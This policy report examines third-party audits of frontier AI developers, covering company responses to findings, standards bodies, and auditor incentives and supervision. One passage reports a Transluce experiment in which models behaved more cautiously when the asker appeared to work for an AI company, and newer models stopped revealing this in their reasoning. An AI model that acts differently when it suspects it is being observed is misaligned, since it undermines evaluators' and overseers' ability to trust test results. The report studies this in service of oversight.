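Even an accurate assessment may not change what a developer does. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happened after government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published 449 evaluation reports between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, and the researchers judged that 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

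The researchers counted a response only if the company named a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and publicly linked it to the finding. They would count a company that quietly fixed a fault as having done nothing. The 86 percent therefore measures how often the public cannot tell whether a company acted, and the share of faults that companies left alone could be much lower. The researchers also looked for effects on government policy and identified some for 40 of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

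Companies could easily leave a better record of how they respond to outside recommendations. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, a family of models with public weights, and described how OpenAI had followed up on them. Readers can compare the recommendations with OpenAI's responses without seeing confidential material.

### Whether the methods keep pace with the models

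In November 2026, METR reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and that testers were finding them harder to measure. One of its measures is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year, the interval between audits under the new Illinois law. Over the eleven weeks that METR spent at Anthropic, they would have grown by about 60 percent.

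Tests with longer tasks are also more expensive to build. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. To find out how long such a task takes, a tester has to watch skilled people do it. Three people would need a total of 81 hours for a 27-hour task, compared with three hours for a one-hour task.

Tests also stop being useful once models pass them every time. In April 2026, a model beat UK AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December, two models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run, so that network can no longer distinguish a model that can barely complete the task from a much stronger one. UK AISI has described independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and these results went out of date within months.

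Tests have also had to change because companies now deploy models as agents that use tools and choose their own approach. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that agents' behavior is fundamentally harder to predict or verify.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that models that recognize tests could also distort developers' own decisions, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie releases and safeguards to test results. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average.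 But Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, and that newer models do not.

Experts disagree about the remedy. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that auditors cannot use such samples to anticipate problems. Auditors probably need both samples of ordinary use, which show what a model does now, and tests, which can put it in situations that have not yet arisen.

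There are also too few people to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. By that standard, METR's two and a half full-time staff could cover only a small part of Anthropic. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, agrees that few organizations can carry out rigorous assessments. It adds that because technical standards are lacking, assessors design their tests differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

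Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is loss of control. Companies rarely make structured claims about this risk that anyone could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good benchmark score may show only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark.

METR's own proposal relies less on test scores. METR wants developers to share evidence about internal incidents, whether their agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developers' own research. It would also examine whether training may have suppressed signs of worse behavior, which would make a short list of incidents less reassuring.

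## Who writes the standards

Two auditors can examine the same developer and reach different conclusions because they chose different tests. A standard would give both the same criteria, and the people who write it would decide in advance what counts as passing.

### What makes a standard auditable

An auditable standard needs a defined object, a measurable requirement, a test method that should give the same result when someone else repeats it, and a pass condition. The pressure test for steam boilers has all four. The object is a finished boiler, which must hold more pressure than it will need to in use. The inspector fills it with water, pumps the water to one and a half times the maximum working pressure, and passes the boiler if it doesn't leak or deform.

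The European Union applies similar criteria to draft standards for its AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission described its checklist in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and anyone should be able to verify compliance objectively.

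"The developer shall assess cyber risk adequately" fails on every point. A developer could write a two-page memo and call it adequate, and an auditor would have no grounds to disagree. Someone could turn this into an auditable requirement in four steps:

1. Define the object. The test applies to the exact version that the developer plans to release, with the tools customers will have but with its safeguards off. A hash of the weights identifies the version.
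2. Choose something to measure. "Cyber risk" covers many dangers, so this requirement takes one: the model must succeed in fewer than 10 percent of attempts to take over a company's computer network without human help.
3. Fix the method. Every attempt uses the same simulated network, the same initial access and the same spending limit. The model succeeds if it retrieves a file that only the network's administrator can open.
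4. Set the pass condition. The model passes if it fails in all of 29 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 10 percent, it would fail 29 times in a row with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7 percent. A clean result therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower.

The standard also has to specify what happens if the model succeeds even once. For example, the developer might have to add safeguards and pass a separate test of them before release. The 29 attempts would cost only about $4,900 at $168 each, the median cost that the UK AI Security Institute recorded for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network.

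The new requirement is much narrower than the old one. It doesn't cover fraud or phishing, and a model that fails on this network might succeed on another. The 10 percent limit is also a judgment about acceptable risk, which technical skill can't settle, but people can argue about the limit now that it is in writing.

### Process standards and performance standards

A performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve, as the boiler test does. A management-system standard sets out how an organization must operate. Such a standard might require the developer to have a written procedure for assessing cyber risk, name the person responsible, keep records and review the procedure every year. An auditor can check all of this without finding out whether the model can break into a network.

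Anthropic is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. It requires an organization to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization decides which apply and justifies leaving out the rest. The organization also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could hold the same certificate but place very different limits on what their models may do.

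Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, said that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes him in its report *Bias baked in* (2025). Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the group that a company could complete every required step for reducing bias in its data and still cause the harm those steps are meant to prevent.

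Process standards last longer than standards that specify tests. ISO standards usually take about three years to write. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, models' time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A simulated network that was challenging when the committee first met would be useless as a test by the time the standard was published, while a rule that someone must approve each release would still make sense. Standard-setters could combine the two by putting the lasting duties in the main text and the tests in an annex that a smaller group updates every few months. That group would have most of the power, because changing the test changes what developers have to achieve.

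### How the main bodies decide

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | One vote per country; a draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts appointed mainly through European national standards bodies | Consensus in working groups, public comment, then usually a vote of the national bodies | Strong once the European Commission approves the standard |
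| NIST, including CAISI | US government staff | The agency decides, usually after public comment | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | No public vote | None |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Independent evaluation organizations | No public vote | None |
| AVERI | A think tank and its co-authors | The authors decide | None |

#### The international committee

SC 42 is the joint AI committee of two international standards organizations, ISO and the IEC. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The data sheet names eleven major published standards or series, on subjects such as terminology, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. Judging by their titles, none is specifically about foundation models. The drafts are more relevant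 to these models, and include one on risks in generative AI systems, one on the quality of those systems' output and a series on testing AI. Another draft would define the data to include in reports of AI incidents.

Auditors already use some of SC 42's work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organizations under ISO/IEC 42001. But SC 42 has not yet published limits for auditors to apply, for example on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack.

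#### The European committee

JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC. It dates from 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Its standards can carry more legal weight than those of SC 42. Once the European Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law (a "presumption of conformity").

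In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten aspects of AI. The first standard, EN 18286, appeared 38 months later, in July 2026. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on October 14, after the Commission approved it. In July the committee was still working on 35 standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity, bias and human oversight.

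Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, and the need for agreement in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. The AI Act also contains requirements that no existing international project covered. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in their technical requirements.

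In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure for developing standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft gets a positive result in the public comment stage, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Companies could then rely on the first version while the committee considers the objections. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) points out that anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body.

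The EU has also postponed the rules that these standards support. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that one group of high-risk AI systems received a 16-month extension, to December 2, 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The Commission had proposed a postponement in November 2025 so that companies would not have to comply before the standards were ready.

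The existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does not cover all of the AI Act's requirements for quality management, so a company certified to it still has work to do. The Commission assessed the standard and found that it differed fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) notes that the Act also requires a strategy for complying with the law, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply.

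EN 18286 is also of limited use for auditing foundation model developers. The Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, whose developers can follow an EU code of practice instead. If a company builds a hiring tool on a foundation model, EN 18286 applies to the company's procedures for the tool, but an auditor could not use it to decide whether the underlying model is too good at hacking.

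#### NIST and its AI center

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups an organization's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists risks such as false information and help with weapons, and suggests actions for each. Organizations choose which suggestions to follow. The framework doesn't define a passing result, so an auditor can use it to organize an examination but has to get the pass threshold from another source.

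In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The risks listed in a government framework can therefore change with the government, even if the technology and the evidence stay the same. For example, an auditor using the revised framework would have less reason to look for misinformation.

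NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Under its earlier name, it drafted guidance on managing the risk that foundation models are misused, which is closer to what a frontier audit covers than the general framework is.

#### Developers and evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its August 2025 report on outside assessment describes what members do or have considered doing. The Forum said it was not prescribing standards, "especially as they do not exist at this time".

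The report is useful as a guide to methods. It distinguishes repeating a developer's test from reviewing the test's design. In a design review, an assessor might ask whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Assessors can also review the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to release a model. The report recommends concentrating repeat tests on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. But it doesn't set thresholds, and members aren't required to follow its advice.

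The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. Readers could use the conditions in the forum's September 2026 letter to judge whether an assessment was independent, but not whether the model was safe enough.

AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage co-founded, contributes proposals, including the four assurance levels. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* lists eight principles in its main paper, among them independence, rigor and continuous monitoring. These principles would help someone draft a standard for auditors, but auditors would still need separate limits for the models.

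### Who sits on the committees

The best evidence on membership is about JTC 21, and two counts of its members appear to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, largely on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who claimed to be involved. Of these, 55 percent worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24 people), 16 percent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 percent came from civil society. But the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

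Both counts may be roughly right, because the corporate share depends heavily on how one classifies consultants. If the first count had classified its 24 consultants as independent, its corporate share would have fallen from 55 to 38 percent. Neither count is a full census. The first misses people who don't advertise their work, and the Commission gave no response rate for the second. CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' affiliations, so outsiders can't determine the actual share.

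Numbers are also an imperfect measure of influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and place several employees on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on it. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organization BEUC, also recalled employees of one company supporting each other from different national delegations.

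The Commission argues that the work requires technical expertise, much of which is in industry. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because such rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a reasonable argument for letting the companies take part, but it doesn't justify concealing whom a consultant represents.

Civil society has some formal power. A group representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year in total to four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. This money covers all their standards work, not only AI. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, the consumer group among the four, with contributing to EN 18286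 from the beginning.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the process. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

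Poorer countries have less say. JTC 21's national members are all European. SC 42 is open to national bodies worldwide, but to take part, a country has to find experts and pay for years of their time. Governments also cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, lists ten members. Kenya is the only one from Africa, and none are from Latin America or South Asia. Who takes part can affect what a standard covers. If a committee wrote a refusal test only in English, a model could pass it and still comply with the same dangerous requests in Swahili.

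### Standards first or audits first?

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US federal framework that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with common standards for the audits. Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, and found that its most important requirements, including the audits, rely on methods and institutions that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several provisions depend on it.

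Khan's main concern is that Congress could cancel state laws immediately and then wait years for the methods that would make the federal rules work. She points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. But she thinks companies could publish comparable safety reports soon, because templates already exist.

OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the missing measurements with developers. Khan sees a risk in that too, because companies that shape the benchmark help decide what counts as dangerous, even if Congress writes a neutral law. CAISI would also have to test models, certify assessors and coordinate with other governments while competing with AI companies for staff.

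One argument for starting with audits is that people learn what to put in a standard by doing audits. The Frontier Model Forum wants testing methods and best practice to develop alongside longer-term standards. After METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, for example, a committee could write a rule against counting missing answers as "no", which it might not have thought of beforehand. JTC 21, by contrast, had to write standards for some legal requirements with little earlier work to draw on.

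Basing standards on existing practice favors companies that already have their own practices. Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that a standard often begins as an empty page, and that companies with an internal policy can set the framework. If early audits follow developers' terms, a later standard could make those terms, including a broad right to redact, the norm.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the auditing firm BABL AI, argues that accountants already have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for examining things other than financial accounts. The standard defines the roles in an engagement, such as who is responsible for the subject, who measures it and who commissions the work. In BABL AI's view, auditors lack only the content specific to AI. This narrows the problem, but the missing content includes the thresholds and test methods that Khan is concerned about.

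Steam boilers are a historical case in which inspection came before a national code. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting and insuring American boilers in 1866. Its inspectors learned which designs and habits led to explosions, and the company developed its own specifications. Boilers still exploded, and in 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued binding construction rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code in 1915.

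The boiler industry therefore did not need a common standard to begin useful inspections, and had far more experience to draw on when it wrote one. But about 40 years passed between the first inspections and the first binding state rules. Khan's warning about sequence also fits this history, since without binding rules, inspectors could not make every owner build a safe boiler.

Boiler inspectors also had advantages that AI auditors lack. Boilers exploded often and in public, so a bad design soon became known. The insurer lost money when its inspectors were wrong, and a boiler stayed much the same for years. AI auditors can quickly gain experience in testing hacking ability, because each attempt on a simulated network gives a clear result. A committee could write a first performance standard from such tests now, provided that it replaced the tests often. Auditors have few clear failures to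 learn from when they assess loss of control, so more audits alone may not produce a good standard for it.

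## Who pays and supervises the auditors

A clear standard helps only if the auditor is willing to report that a developer has failed it. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It can replace a strict auditor the next year, and other auditors who notice will have a reason to be lenient even if no company asks them to be.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious flaw and is deciding whether to report it. Reporting it costs the auditor rF on average, where r is the chance that an adverse report loses the client and F is the value of that client's future fees. Hiding it costs qL on average, where q is the chance that somebody exposes the false clean report and L is the resulting loss from lawsuits, fines and departing clients. Honest reporting pays when

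qL > rF

As an invented example, suppose F is $3 million, of which $1.2 million would come from two more annual audits and $1.8 million from consulting. Let r be 50 percent, q 5 percent and L $10 million. Then rF is $1.5 million and qL is $0.5 million, so the auditor gains $1 million on average by lying. The table changes one term at a time.

| Reform | Change | qL | rF | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
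| None | | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| An outside body chooses the auditor | r falls from 50 to 5 percent | $0.5 million | $0.15 million | Yes |
| A second team repeats one audit in five | q rises from 5 to 24 percent | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| A false report costs the auditor its license | L rises from $10 million to $40 million | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| The auditor may not sell consulting to the client | F falls from $3 million to $1.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | No |

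The 24 percent figure assumes that a repeat audit always exposes a false report. The ban on consulting helps, but with these numbers it isn't enough by itself.

The condition leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest when lying would pay, and unconscious bias, which can make an auditor lenient without any calculation. It also leaves out risks other than lost fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and that auditors, who have far less money than developers, might therefore turn down the riskiest systems. F can also be something other than money, such as access. An assessor who charges nothing still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model, and may soften a finding to get it.

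### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

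Few people trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

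- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
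- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 percent of those plants as within the legal limit, and 73 percent as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found that 59 percent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

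The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The researchers could rule out that it simply attracted more honest audit firms, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

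About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28 percent. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution.

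The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behavior mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a threat of closure or disconnection.

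The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if there were no re-checks, and auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business without random assignment.

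Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed price. But the state had not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the system but made no changes. The success of the full package is therefore weak evidence that the version in use works, as q may still be low there.

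### Few developers and few auditors

The trial supports taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, but an AI regulator would have far fewer auditors to draw on. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time. If four organizations could audit a certain developer, but one had advised it and another had just hired its former head of safety, a random draw would have only two candidates left and its result would be fairly predictable.

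Learning how a frontier developer works also takes much longer than learning to sample a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when the initial cost is high. A three-year assignment that the developer can't end would keep r low throughout, but it would also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the staff.

Re-checks suit tests with a definite result, such as how often a model refuses a set of requests, better than judgments about a company's safety culture, on which two honest auditors could disagree. The engineering colleges that did the re-checks in Gujarat were not competing for the work they checked. If three AI auditors took turns checking one another, each would have a reason to be lenient, so government institutes or universities may be better suited to re-checking.

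Another common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. If its clients all pay the same fees, an auditor needs at least ten to stay within 10 percent and seven to stay within 15 percent. The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers only nine developers, so even an auditor that worked for all of them would need other clients to stay within 10 percent. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

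Many experts own equity in AI companies, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell it quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from holding equity in the company they audit, and would let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

### Ways to pay for audits

Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from direct payment by developers before the market grows much larger, but they don't recommend a particular replacement because there is so little evidence. The table compares five funding sources.

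| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Easy to arrange; those who create the risk pay for checking it | The developer can reward leniency if it also chooses the auditor | Certification of management systems |
| The industry, through a levy | No single company controls an auditor's fee | The companies may together control the body that spends the money | FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers |
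| An insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a risk | It has little reason to look for harms its policies exclude | The boiler insurers of the 19th century |
| Government | Auditors don't need to please developers | Political pressure; salaries below the industry's | The UK AI Security Institute, with about £66 million a year |
| Philanthropy | Auditors can work without fees | Donors can leave or have interests of their own | METR |

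A levy would not have to be large. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million. That would cover ten audits at $1 million each, the estimated minimum cost of an audit at the second of the four assurance levels.

The researchers in the Gujarat trial raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial does not show who should pay. Under the state's later scheme, the plants pay again, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the price. Developers could likewise pay for AI audits without controlling the auditors.

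Insurers seem well placed to pay or supervise auditors because they profit from accurate information about risk. Brundage and colleagues expect them to be most useful for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. An insurer can't easily price a catastrophe that has never happened, and its losses would stop at bankruptcy even if the damage exceeded its funds.

Organizations that work on AI audits are funded in several ways. METR relies on donations, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its 2026 assessment. AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents and stands to gain if audits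 become routine. Commercial auditors such as Schellman, Anthropic's certifier, charge the organizations they assess.

### Enron and Boeing

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also its consultant. Brundage and colleagues recount that Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore sometimes checked arrangements it had helped to design, and an adverse report would have put its consulting fees at risk as well as its audit fees.

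Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. In the condition, the restrictions on services lower F, while the PCAOB's inspections and penalties raise q and L. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

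Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking in audits. Supervision has not ended poor auditing, but without inspectors the public would have known less about it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating safety approval to the company being regulated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees, whose jobs and careers depended on the company, approve much of the aircraft on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96 percent of the parts itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees who represented the FAA perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection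 for whistleblowers.

An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company is in a better position than a Boeing employee, because the company doesn't pay the evaluator's salary. But the FAA had also come to depend on Boeing's expertise. A government that can't judge an AI audit for itself could end up approving whatever the auditor or the developer sends it.

### Accreditation

Accreditation is one existing way to supervise auditors. An accreditor (the ANSI National Accreditation Board, for the certifier Schellman) examines the certifier's procedures and files and watches some of its auditors at work. If the certifier does poor work, the accreditor can suspend or withdraw its accreditation, which raises L.

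Certifiers that issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, must themselves meet another standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It builds on the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including those on impartiality, and adds requirements specific to AI, such as what the audit team must know. An accreditor can therefore check whether a certifier's audit team understood AI, although auditors who can assess a management system may not be able to test a model.

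Fees also create a conflict of interest for accreditors, because the certifiers they oversee pay them and can choose among accreditors in different countries. International agreements under which accreditors examine one another reduce this problem, but developers' fees still fund both certifiers and accreditors.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation program for frontier AI auditors. It would have a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academic researchers help while the profession grows.

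In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026), Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, argues for stricter rules on who may assess AI companies. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if customers or governments demanded it. She objects that a September agreement between the White House and AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Enron's history supports her warning about firms that assess controls they helped design, but it does not show that accredited firms like hers are best placed to test frontier models. She acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

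### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to supervise AI auditors. A government would have final approval over its standards. The nonprofit would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or revoke their credentials. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether both reach the same conclusion. As a private organization, it could pay its staff more than a government agency does.

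The design is meant to prevent several kinds of capture. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, funding would come from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members. Involving several governments would make the body harder for any one of them to control, but also harder to set up.

Another difficulty with the proposal is that the body would have to hire inspectors who understand frontier AI from the same few hundred people who could be doing audits. It would also need legislation to gain real power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, donors, investors, insurers and AI companies pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on the number and quality of audits. Such reports could raise q a little, since a weak audit would be more likely to attract attention, but nobody could lose a license because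 of them.

### An industry-funded body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. Unlike the PCAOB, which supervises auditors, Hassabis's body would test the AI models itself.

Demis Hassabis proposed a global AI watchdog funded by the leading developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis hoped the watchdog would be working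 by the end of the year.

Industry leaders quickly supported the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC. Supporters can fairly argue that developers have the money and expertise, and that a voluntary body could start work sooner than one that needs a new law.

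FINRA's record is less encouraging. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG works for law firms in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but it based the count on public records.

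The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory. He also called for independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards, which would mean the body was not the only judge of the companies that fund it.

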